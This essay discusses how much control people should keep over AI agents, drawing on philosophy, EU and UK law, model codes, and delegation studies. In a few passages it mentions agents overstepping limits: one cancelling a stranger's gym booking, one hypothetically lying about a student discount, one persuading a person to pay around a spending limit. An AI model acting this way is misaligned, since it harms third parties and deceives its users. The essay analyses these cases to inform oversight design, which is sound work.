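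Another of Susienka's arguments concerns the people who hand over the decisions. A judge who has to impose a sentence herself may ask whether the law that requires it is just. A machine that predicts what the law requires won't refuse to apply it, though juries sometimes have. One could answer that officials who ignore the law also do harm, and that legislators can reconsider laws without judges. But legislators need to hear how a law works in practice, and the judges who impose its penalties are well placed to tell them.

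This kind of respect is owed to the person being judged, so they should be able to waive it. Susienka wouldn't stop people from choosing an AI judge, and she says people who have experienced biased treatment might want one. The argument supports letting Ruth's father have a surgeon make the decision, but not requiring him to.

### Choices that shape the person who makes them

Sometimes there may be no better judge to defer to. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) gives the example of someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a musician. Accountancy offers more security and music more artistic pleasure. Neither seems better overall, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary would make accountancy the better choice, and it doesn't seem to.

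The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". She thinks a person can commit to one of them and so give herself a new reason to choose it, for example by deciding to be someone who puts music first. An AI can calculate which job pays more, but it can't make that commitment for her. Kozlovski concludes that people who delegate hard choices give up the power to shape who they are. He also rejects the simpler rule that people should keep high-stakes decisions, since they already let AI trade shares. He rejects the rule that they should keep personal decisions too, because if there were a correct answer about which job suited someone, it would be absurd to ignore it because the question was personal.

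The argument depends on hard choices having no best answer. They may be hard only because we are ignorant of something, in which case an AI might find the answer. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) lists such ignorance as one of four leading explanations. But an agent can't easily tell the two kinds of choice apart. If someone commits to tennis over football when the two are on a par, she will choose tennis again next time, just as she would if she had always preferred it. An agent that learns from her behaviour will conclude that tennis is better for her and won't notice that she could have decided otherwise.

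Villiger also discusses transformative choices, in which people can't know what an outcome is worth to them until they have lived it, and living it may change what they value. The standard example, from the philosopher L. A. Paul, is becoming a parent. Even with data on thousands of parents like Ruth, an AI would have difficulty predicting the value of parenthood for her, partly because utilities have no fixed zero or unit. One can replace every utility u with au + b, where a is positive, and describe the same preferences. If another woman's utility from parenthood is 40, converting that number to Ruth's scale requires two known outcomes that link the scales, as the freezing and boiling points of water link Celsius and Fahrenheit, and Villiger sees no such outcomes.

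Ratings such as "liked" or "extremely liked" avoid that problem but are imprecise, since two people may mean different things by them. An AI could also read Ruth's messages and count the baby videos she watches. But it would still have to generalise from other people to infer from the videos how much she would value being a parent.

Ruth could fairly reply that a rough prediction is better than none. If nine out of ten women very similar to her were glad they had children, that seems worth knowing. Villiger answers that even with an accurate prediction, she wouldn't know how much weight to give her current values against those she would have as a parent. Philosophers disagree about how she ought to weigh them.

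Ruth might still choose badly, because she knows as little about her future as the agent does. But nobody can show that she would do better by following the agent, so it can't meet Raz's test. She is also the one who will have to live as the person her choice makes her. The agent can still help her decide. Villiger thinks that talking to an AI can help people find reasons they recognise as their own, and they can do this while still making the decision themselves.

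### Whether people accept being governed

A government agency that uses AI to decide who receives benefits exercises power over people who can't turn to another provider. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance doesn't make such power legitimate. Power is legitimate, in Abiri's sense, when the people subject to it widely believe it is rightful. For example, social media companies gave people an unprecedented ability to publish, yet the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules for speech.

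What people believe about power isn't the same as what makes it rightful. A popular government can be unjust, and people might reject a fair system because of a rumour. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean that people accept a system's authority. Because people resist systems they don't accept, his argument gives deployers a practical reason to care about acceptance, but not a moral one. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes the stronger claim that a democratic community must be able to determine whether those in power govern it legitimately, so the powerful owe its members explanations they can understand. The philosopher Anna Stilz holds that people have an interest in institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities.

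Raz's test also seems weakest here. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the test is inadequate for political authorities, and Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that it can't explain where democratic authority comes from. For example, a committee of experts might set taxes better than an elected parliament, but citizens could still object that they had no say.

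However, the complaint is about who makes the rules, so putting an official in charge of every case doesn't answer it. Abiri recommends that institutions the public already recognises should set the rules, and that people should be given reasons they can follow and be able to get an impartial review. He accepts that explaining every output may be impossible, and suggests published principles and plain-language letters for serious decisions. An AI that applies a parliament's rules, with a working appeal, could satisfy most of this, while a human moderator applying a company's private rules might not. Abiri thinks the court-like Oversight Board that Meta created for its platforms can improve how the company uses its power, but doesn't justify the company having that power.

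*Artificial intelligence and democracy*, a 2025 paper on digital authoritarianism, says algorithms should assist people in making political decisions, not replace them. Requiring human control over political decisions is easier to defend than requiring it in every case, because a parliament decides what the rules are for, while a benefits office mostly applies them.

### Reasons to give people less control than they ask for

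The simplest argument against a constraint is that it may burden other people, as Martin's cyclist illustrates. All the bank's customers pay Dana's salary, including those who would rather have lower fees. Societies accept such burdens to protect a right, as they do with jury trials. But they made that choice publicly and for everyone, whereas a customer who asks for Dana has made it only for herself. Burdens on others can also count in favour of control, since each handover may slightly reduce everyone's influence over institutions.

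When people want control because of a false belief, the deployer has reason to correct the belief rather than defer to the preference. But the deployer often gains from the correction, so a bank that would save $5,000 a month by removing Dana isn't the best judge of whether its customers are biased. It could let outsiders run the test, publish the automated check's errors along with Dana's, and keep approval available to customers who still want it. If it removes the control without persuading anyone, it overrules its customers without correcting their belief.

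Preferences also change. Users of Claude Code let the agent work without approvals more often as they gain experience, so a product built around what beginners want may soon annoy them. But preferences can also change without learning. Villiger describes how a film service can make its predictions come true. If it keeps recommending films that a viewer only moderately enjoys, she keeps watching them because searching takes time, and she comes to like them through familiarity. Users might get used to an agent in the same way. To test this, a developer could give some users a good agent and others a mediocre one that is equally pleasant to use, with only low-stakes tasks. If both groups give up control at the same rate, they are responding to familiarity rather than to the agents' records.

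The last argument is that ineffective control deceives people. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify its use and show evidence that any human oversight of it works.

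One could defend an approval step that doesn't protect customers because some people want it anyway, like the man who enjoys tapping "approve". The bank deceives customers only if it lets them think that tapping the button protects them, so it can keep the button and tell them what tapping it does.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

The law professor Aziz Huq brought many of these arguments together in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he examined the possible justifications for such a right against the state and found each inadequate. Human decisions aren't reliably more accurate across a population. People's interest in being heard and given reasons doesn't always require a human to decide, and humans also judge by crude categories and leave their real reasons unstated. The wider harms of automation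 don't support a general right either. Huq would limit machine decisions where the technology falls short and give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

In the narrow statistical sense, a prediction tool is calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates, so that about 20% of the borrowers it gives a 20% risk of default do default. Calibration alone would protect people very little. If a fifth of all borrowers default, a tool that gives every applicant a 20% risk is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Huq's right therefore has to cover more than calibration, and he includes concerns about privacy, discrimination and fair procedure.

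Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* points out that having a human hear appeals can increase the number of errors, for instance if wealthy parents get their children's correct low grades raised. Suppose a system grades 1,000 students and gets 100 wrong, 50 of them too low. Twenty of those 50 students appeal, and reviewers correct 15 of their grades. But 200 students with correct grades also appeal, and reviewers wrongly raise 50 of those grades. The number of errors rises from 100 to 135.

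This is a good argument against appeals with inaccurate reviewers. If reviewers wrongly raised only five grades, errors would fall to 90. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. An appeal can reveal a fact the system never had, such as a student's illness on the day of the exam, which a check on average accuracy might miss.

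Other replies to Huq don't depend on accuracy. A talk at the University of Oxford identified human dignity as one possible basis for the right, and the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons as another. Both are close to Susienka's view. If she is right, Huq's comparison of error rates leaves out something that matters to the person judged, though only in some decisions. People don't need a fellow human to bear the moral weight of calculating a parking fine, for example.

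Langford (2020) asks critics of automation to weigh machine failures against human ones, and supporters of a right to a human decision should make that comparison. Huq's argument succeeds against a general right, but not against one limited to grave decisions that the human has the time and knowledge to make.

### What the law requires

Many governments have endorsed the right to a human decision, which Huq doubts, and most Americans say they want such a right. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay as supporters, though much of this support appears only in ethics guidelines. The right also appears in treaties. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* notes that an African Union convention containing it came into force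 in June 2023.

The best-known binding rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", but offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

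The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add a human who does little. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't escape the rule just by having an employee pass on the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article therefore requires human final authority, but it doesn't give applicants a right to choose who decides, and it doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. It also doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National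 Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions automatically in more circumstances than before, provided that they inform people, let them contest the decision, and let them get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. Illinois tightened its rules the same year, banning AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, although licensed therapists may use it for supporting tasks.

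Under the British law, the person affected has to ask for a human, so the law imposes little burden when nobody minds. It helps only people who know about the right and have the energy to use it. The Illinois law also protects people who would never have complained, but it overrides those who would rather confide in a machine. The danger that an AI therapist might harm people who are in no state to judge it justifies this better than respect for patients does, because patients can waive what they are owed out of respect.

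### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask of their models

Even before a deployer sets an agent's permissions, the rules AI companies write for their models influence how much control people have. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, alongside avoiding harm, honesty, human agency and care. Under it, models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

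Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Microsoft's draft is closer to treating control as a constraint, because it doesn't let a model trade control for a better result. OpenAI leaves more to the model's judgement within its boundaries. The difference would matter if Ruth told her agent to get her to the wedding for under $600 and the only flight cost $610. An agent guided by her values might see that she cared more about the wedding than about ten dollars and buy the ticket. Under a strict reading of Microsoft's rule, the agent would have to stop. Under both codes the agent should probably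 ask her, but she might be teaching and unable to answer before the last seat sells.

The rule is easier to justify when the agent's judgement could harm someone else. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation was serving its user's stated goal. A firm rule against working around restrictions would have let the stranger keep her place in the class, though the user would not have got one. But neither code proves how a model will act, and Microsoft hadn't yet used its draft in training. Both codes also leave open whether Ruth gets to approve an ordinary purchase, because what is best for her depends on her and on the task.

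### When each treatment is most defensible

If a choice affects only the chooser, a deployer should treat her wish to decide for herself as a constraint when making the choice herself matters more than choosing well, or when nobody can better predict what the outcome will be worth to her. The deployer shouldn't have an AI write Ruth's letter or choose her career unless she asks. She can hand over these decisions because the constraint protects her power to decide, which includes the power to delegate.

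A customer's wish to handle routine matters herself, such as electricity bills, is better treated as a cost than as a limit on deployment. The company can charge her what her approval costs it, but it doesn't need to stop her from reviewing, because any money she loses by reviewing badly is her own. If the company thinks she overestimates how well she reviews, it should show her the record of her reviews and leave her setting unchanged.

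When a choice puts others at risk, the chooser's preference can't constrain deployment on its own, because the interests of the people at risk count equally. The preference has to be weighed against those interests, as with Martin's insurance. A ban on human control becomes defensible when the harm is serious, the evidence is good and a safe alternative is cheap. If the evidence is still weak, it is better to let people keep control while gathering more evidence.

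The preference should limit deployment for decisions about another person, such as a prison sentence or an operation, when the decision is grave, the human decision-maker has the time and skill to make a real decision, and the person affected hasn't waived the right to a human decision. If the decision-maker lacks the time or skill, the institution has to provide them or admit that it isn't offering a human decision. For small decisions, a good appeal process is usually enough.

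Human final authority needs separate treatment because an agent that nobody can stop puts other people at risk too, even if its user would give up that authority. Requiring it is most defensible when an agent could do serious and irreversible harm to others and nobody can yet verify that it will stay within its instructions. The bank may decide that it no longer needs Dana to approve each payment, but it still needs somebody who can shut the payment agents down.

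## How to divide decisions between a person and an agent

Approving payments and stopping the payment agents are separate powers, so the bank can give up one and keep the other. Most tasks can be split in a similar way. Ruth can arrange part of her trip to the wedding herself and hand over the rest.

### Splitting the task

Wheeler and colleagues divide delegation into four parts. Execution is how much of the work the agent does, and leadership is how much it directs that work. Collaboration is how much the person takes part while the work is under way. Authority is whether the person can approve, change or overrule important steps. For example, the agent might do all of Ruth's searching and form-filling, while she decides that arriving on Friday is worth an extra $40, answers a question about her cousin's flight and confirms the purchase. She could also let the agent lead and only confirm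 the purchase herself.

The survey behind this scheme ran from April to July 2026 and covered 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life, choosing how much of the task the AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.07 for personal finance and 1.51 for mental health. Participants gave the AI the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%, so most ratings fell in between.

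People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for trust, expected savings and other factors. The effect was small. Someone with the greatest worry would want about 0.3 points less automation than someone with none, while the same distance on the trust scale was associated with a difference of about 1.9 points. Still, better agents might remove distrust, but they won't remove this reason for keeping a task.

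How much collaboration people thought a task needed didn't predict how much of it they wanted the AI to do. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that taking part in a task and handing it over aren't opposites. That is plausible, but they asked what the task would need to succeed, so the answers are forecasts rather than preferences. They also didn't have people rate authority, so their evidence on it comes from 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and describe it as a recurring preference, yet people explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8% of the answers. Others may have taken that power for granted. The four parts are a good checklist for a designer, but the survey doesn't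 show which of them most people would keep.

### Choosing a form of control for each part

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role they leave to the user. They follow one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, through five roles:

- An operator plans and does the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when she wants help.
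- A collaborator edits the agent's plan, shares out the work and can take over any step.
- A consultant comments on the plan and the drafts, but the agent does the work and she may have no way to take over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency stop, and nothing else.

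Feng and colleagues argue that designers can choose the user's role whatever the agent's abilities. They can have a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, adopts their five roles and calls for stricter governance as the user does less. But the role alone is a poor measure of risk because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can earn money on its own may be about as risky as one that needs a simple approval first.

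The common forms of control fit onto this scale as follows:

| Form of control | User's role | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing it oneself, with help on request | Operator | Doing it matters to her, or she is the expert and errors are costly | The task is dull and frequent |
| Approving a plan | Collaborator or consultant | The choice of means matters | The plan changes once work starts |
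| Approving single actions | Approver | Actions are few, costly and hard to undo | Requests are frequent or hard to judge |
| A delay in which to veto | Between approver and observer | Waiting costs little and she will see the notice | She is busy or asleep |
| Limits on money or scope | Any | Someone can state the bad outcomes in advance | The harm falls within the limit |
| A stop control | Observer | Harm builds up slowly while someone watches | The harm takes a second |
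| Review afterwards | Observer | Actions can be undone | The damage is permanent |
| A human on request | Outside the scale | The decision affects other people, and few will object | Those people don't know they can ask |

Approving a plan lets Ruth influence the agent's methods before it spends anything. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions. But a plan to "find the cheapest suitable flight" doesn't specify what the agent will count as suitable, so she may still want to confirm the purchase.

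With a veto delay, the agent tells the user that it will send a message in ten minutes unless she objects. If she agrees, she doesn't have to do anything. But the agent also treats her silence as consent, which is a mistake if she is teaching and hasn't seen the notice. With an approval request, the agent waits until she answers, so a missed notice holds up the message even if she would have agreed. The delay therefore suits actions that she would nearly always allow and that would do modest harm if she missed the notice.

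Limits restrict what an agent can do rather than how often it must ask. In a 2023 OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. A $50 spending limit would have prevented this even with nobody watching. But an agent can get round some limits. If it may send emails but not make payments, it could persuade a person to pay. A limit on scope should therefore also cover what the agent may ask other people to do.

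Shavit and colleagues also suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. They add that an agent can "time out" after a while and wait for someone to reauthorise it, which helps when the user has forgotten it is still working.

Being able to reach a human on request mostly helps people other than the user. Ruth's landlord, for instance, may be content to arrange repairs with her agent as long as he can reach Ruth if he and the agent disagree. These forms of control can also be combined. Ruth's agent might keep a log, work within a spending limit and confirm large purchases with her. She would want a stop control whatever else she chose.

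### What a person needs in order to step in

Any of these controls can be on the screen and still be useless. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have enough control to change its course in time. They think companies tend to supply pause buttons and confirmation prompts but neglect to help people understand and observe the agent, partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

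The evidence comes from a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the results. The researchers found the error only by examining how the agent had worked.

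An agent acting for Ruth can go wrong in the same way. If it falsely claims a student discount to get a low fare, the price alone will look like success. But she can't review everything an agent does either. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words, to work out which two cities, among the birthplaces of American presidents, are farthest apart from west to east.

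One of the biologists had a better method. A fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so he plotted the position of one leg on each side and checked that the two lines moved in opposite directions. If they moved together, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Ruth's approval screen could likewise show details that would reveal a mistake: the arrival time beside the start of the ceremony, the full price including her suitcase, whether the ticket is refundable, and any claim the agent made in her name.

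The designer of this kind of screen has to know which errors matter. Users can help by giving the agent more instructions at the start, which Passi and Singh call steering, but spelling out every detail would take away the point of delegating. Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build agents to make the work easy to inspect, and those that deploy them to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the work. These demands are sensible, though the fieldwork doesn't measure how many more errors reviewers would catch if companies met them.

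### When a small power to adjust is worth having

A person may be happy with an agent's decision as long as she can alter it a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. Everyone learned that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between their own predictions and the model's unchanged predictions, and 32% chose the model's. In another group, who could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use the model.

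In a follow-up with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. The share rose to 71% when they could change them by 5 or 10 percentiles, and to 68% when they could change them by 2. A change of 2 percentiles can do little to correct errors that average 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say without caring much how large it was.

Even so, the power to adjust served them well. In the second round of a third experiment, people chose how to make their predictions:

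| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| The model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Their own predictions | 24.5 |

The difference between the unchanged model and the slightly adjusted one could be due to chance, so the adjustments themselves achieved little. The benefit came from getting people to use the model at all. In another experiment, letting people adjust predictions increased their use of a human stranger's predictions about as much as their use of an algorithm's, which again suggests that they were not just reacting to machines.

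A company that added sliders to its products because of these results would help customers if the algorithm was better than their own judgement, as it was here. But people responded much more to having a slider than to what it let them do, so a slider might also lead customers to accept an algorithm that serves the company's interests over theirs. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had been able to adjust the model afterwards rated it more highly, relative to themselves, than people who hadn't. The second group hadn't made predictions of their own, which may explain part of the difference, but a feeling of control may also have raised people's opinion of the model even if it performed no better.

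Letting a person adjust an algorithm's decision improves results if the person knows something the algorithm doesn't and can change the decision enough to use that knowledge. Ruth knows that lunch with her brother-in-law takes three hours. If the agent lets her change her train time by three hours, she can catch her flight, whereas a 15-minute limit would merely pacify her. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments may increase accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. If Ruth has no such information, a narrow range limits the harm her own worse guesses can do. She may still like being able to make small changes, and the company can offer them without deceiving her as long as it tells her how little they do.

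### Travel, bills and messages in numbers

Ruth can now work out which of her agent's actions should need her approval. For each kind of action, she uses the earlier formula to estimate the gain from review, adds her control premium and subtracts the cost of her time. If the total is positive, she should approve each action of that kind individually; otherwise, she should let the agent act without her approval.

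Suppose again that she catches half of the bad proposals, refuses 3% of the good ones and values her time at $20 an hour. The other figures are also invented:

| Action | Share that go wrong | Loss from a bad one | Loss from refusing a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a non-refundable flight | 10% | $150 | $10 |
| Pay the electricity bill | 1% | $20 | $5 |
| Pay someone for the first time | 4% | $300 | $5 |
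| Confirm an appointment by message | 2% | $10 | $1 |
| Dispute a repair bill with the landlord | 5% | $60 | $1 |

For the flight, review gains 0.1 × $150 × 0.5 from the bad bookings she stops and loses 0.9 × $10 × 0.03 from the good ones she refuses, which comes to $7.23. She would give up another dollar for the sake of having the last word, and she spends six minutes, worth $2, checking. Approval is therefore worth $6.23 to her. The same calculation for every action gives:

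| Action | Gain from review | Control premium | Cost of time | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $7.23 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $6.23 | Approve |
| Electricity bill | −$0.05 | $0.00 | $0.33 | −$0.38 | Let the agent pay |
| First payment | $5.86 | $0.00 | $1.00 | $4.86 | Approve |
| Appointment | $0.07 | $0.00 | $0.17 | −$0.10 | Let the agent send |
| Dispute | $1.47 | $0.25 | $0.33 | $1.39 | Approve |

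The control premium must exclude anything Ruth expects to gain by catching errors. If she says she would pay $5 to approve flights because the agent might pick a bad one, most of that $5 is already counted in the gain from review. She should name her premium only after seeing how many errors she catches.

Her letter to her sister needs a different comparison, because she is deciding whether to write it herself rather than whether to approve a draft. Suppose the agent's letter would be just as good, writing it herself would take two hours, worth $40 in total, and she values writing it herself at $100. She is then $60 better off writing it. Approving the agent's draft would take two minutes but give her none of that $100 in value, because she would not be the author.

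This division also protects Ruth's attention. Suppose that in a month the agent books one flight, pays five regular bills and one new payee, confirms 40 appointments and disputes one repair bill. Ruth would get 48 requests if she approved everything, but she gets only three under this division. Testers in Anthropic's study caught about 14% of dangerous commands. If Ruth did no better, she would still gain $0.83 by approving the flight and $0.54 by approving the first payment. But testers caught only 5% after 50 or more requests, and at that rate she would lose by approving either. Requests about appointments could therefore use up the attention she needs for flights and make her approval of flights worthless.

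She could reduce the requests further by letting the agent send new payees up to $50 without her approval. If these small payments go wrong as often as larger ones, requiring her approval for a $50 payment would be worth 0.04 × $50 × 0.5 − 0.96 × $5 × 0.03 − $1, or −$0.14, so she should require it only for larger payments.

### When the same action needs a different control

Suppose the airline now lets Ruth cancel a flight within a day for $5. When the booking appears in her calendar that evening, she would spot any mistake she would have spotted on the approval screen. Approving beforehand now saves her only 0.1 × 0.5 × $5, or $0.25, on the mistakes she notices. She loses $0.27 by refusing good flights, so the gain from review is −$0.02 and the total is −$1.02. The agent should book the flight and tell her. The mistakes she wouldn't notice still cost as much as before, but approval wouldn't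 have caught them either.

It also matters who pays for mistakes. Suppose the bank promises to refund payments made to fraudsters, which reduces Ruth's loss from a bad first payment to $20 and leaves the bank with the other $280. Approving is now worth −$0.74 to her, so she would turn approval off if she alone controlled the setting. Yet her approval would save the bank an average of $5.60 per payment, so together they would still gain $4.86, as before. The bank therefore has a reason to require her approval, pay her for it or run a better check of its own.

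A user's approval protects other people even less when the user gains from harming them. If the agent could get Ruth a seat by cancelling a stranger's reservation, asking Ruth would give the decision to the person who wants the seat. Most people would refuse, but the stranger shouldn't have to depend on that. The deployer should forbid the action even if the user approves it, and the person harmed should be able to reach a human who can undo it.

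### Defaults and people who differ

Few people will make these calculations, so many decisions will depend on the agent's default settings. People often keep a default because they are busy, don't know the setting exists, or assume the company chose it for a good reason.

An agent can ask for approval that a user doesn't want, or act without approval that a user does want, and these mistakes don't cost the same. Suppose an agent shows users every email before sending it, and those who don't want this turn it off after three requests, which have taken $0.60 worth of their time. If the agent instead sends emails without asking, suppose users who wanted to check them learn this only after one goes to the wrong person, which costs them $30. Asking is then the cheaper default if more than about 2% of users want to be asked. Acting without asking is the better default for searching a user's own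 files, where a mistake costs almost nothing.

Shavit and colleagues suggest defaults for the agent's judgement too. When it lacks instructions, it should choose the least disruptive way of reaching the goal and assume that users don't want it to spend their money. Users can overrule these defaults, but they don't have to think of them in advance.

Averages are a poor guide to what individual users want. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 17% of ratings in personal finance were for giving the AI the whole task and 19% were for giving it none. In the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues, about a quarter of people would pay to have a stranger choose for them. A company could therefore start with cautious defaults and let users change them separately for each kind of action.

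Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, suggest permissions like those on a phone. The agent might always ask before sending email, never ask before searching files, and ask once before writing a file and remember the answer. They also warn that too many settings may lead people to ignore them all and accept permissions that are much too loose or too strict. A few settings based on whether an action affects anything outside the user's own files, costs money or can't be undone would cover most of Ruth's cases.

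At work, an employer may decide how much workers delegate to AI. Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2026), in *A Human-in-Control Model*, propose a theory of how workers keep a sense of control when their workplace encourages or limits delegation. They point out that limits can be disruptive too, for workers who would rather delegate. For example, an employer who bans agents out of respect for human judgement may leave a worker copying figures between spreadsheets when she would rather have an agent do it.

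### Regret and what people actually delegate

A division of decisions that seems sensible in theory can still leave people unhappy. Pochampally and colleagues studied 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw, the software from the gym incident, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student the message. In another, it identified which version of an assignment the student should submit, where an error could have lowered the student's grade.

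On a five-point scale, the students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and 2.40 for the assignment, although the researchers had classed the assignment as higher-stakes. The agent only gave advice about the assignment, so the students could check the advice before acting on it. All 20 named the missing confirmation as a concern about the email. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent did something the user wouldn't have authorised, even if the agent did it well. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

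The study can't show exactly what caused the regret. The email was irreversible, visible to someone else and socially delicate, and every student did the tasks in the same order. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been about its quality. Designers can still act on the result by showing users a message before the agent sends it for the first time, even if they have said "send".

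People may not use agents the way they say they want to. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded how 73 undergraduates carried out 16 tasks on a website, such as creating posts and deleting users. One group had only the ordinary interface, a second could also use an AI assistant, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

The students who had the assistant didn't use it less for riskier operations. They exchanged an average of 0.39 messages with it per operation, both for deletions and for lookups. About half of the variation in its use came from differences between people, and the instruction to rely on it raised use only modestly. Perhaps some people are more inclined to delegate, but Dizon and colleagues didn't measure the students' attitudes. The students also had little reason to be careful, because they were deleting records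 from a website built for the study. Message counts don't show whether someone deleted a user casually or checked the name twice first.

The two studies are still consistent, because the students who used OpenClaw objected after an email had gone out, and those on the website didn't hold back from delegating beforehand. Designers therefore can't rely on users to avoid delegating dangerous actions. Dizon and colleagues recommend building previews, confirmations and undo functions into the assistant itself and making them at least as strong as those in the ordinary interface.

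They also advise against making delegation the default, since even an explicit instruction didn't lead everyone to delegate. Their advice may be right, but this reason for it is weak. A default takes effect when people do nothing, so it could change behaviour much more than an instruction they had to act on. That is a better reason to choose the default carefully.

### Checking the division and revising it

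Before release, a developer can measure how much human involvement a task needs. Feng and colleagues propose first running the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a required success rate, the developer repeats the test with a person who only approves or rejects, then with one who gives advice, and so on, increasing the person's involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. This identifies the least involvement that gives good results, but it doesn't measure how much people would like, and the helpers in a test may be more attentive than customers.

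After release, a deployer can look at several signs together, because each is ambiguous alone. If Ruth has refused none of her last 100 requests, the agent may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. The deployer can check by planting requests she should refuse. If she refuses them, her review works, but the agent may be making few mistakes for her to catch. If she approves them, the deployer should send her fewer requests, make them clearer or replace her approval with an automated check.

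A high refusal rate is also ambiguous, because Ruth may be catching errors or the agent may have misunderstood what she likes. If she keeps refusing early flights, a standing instruction against them would prevent the repeated proposals and refusals. Frequent interruptions suggest that the agent asks too late or not at all, particularly if she interrupts at the same step each time. The deployer should also record whether each interruption came before or after the harm.

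To check for regret, the deployer can show Ruth a few completed actions each month and ask whether each result was good and whether she would have wanted the agent to ask first. If the results are bad, the agent needs fixing. If they are good but she wanted to be asked, the setting needs changing. If she regrets nothing, the deployer could try having the agent ask her less often, starting with actions she can undo.

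It takes a long record to justify removing a control. If an agent has paid 300 bills without an error, one can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 100 wrong. Ruth pays five regular bills a month, so she would need five years to see that many. The company can combine thousands of customers' records in a day, and it should publish the combined record so that she can use it to decide. After a major update, the company has to start a new record, because the existing one describes the old agent.

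### Requests that wear people down

People sometimes widen an agent's permissions only to stop it from asking. If an agent requests approval for every calendar entry and shows a large "always allow" button, the user will soon click it. The agent can then change the calendar without asking, and perhaps handle email too if the button covers both. The company's records will show that the user chose to delegate more, even if the user only wanted fewer requests.

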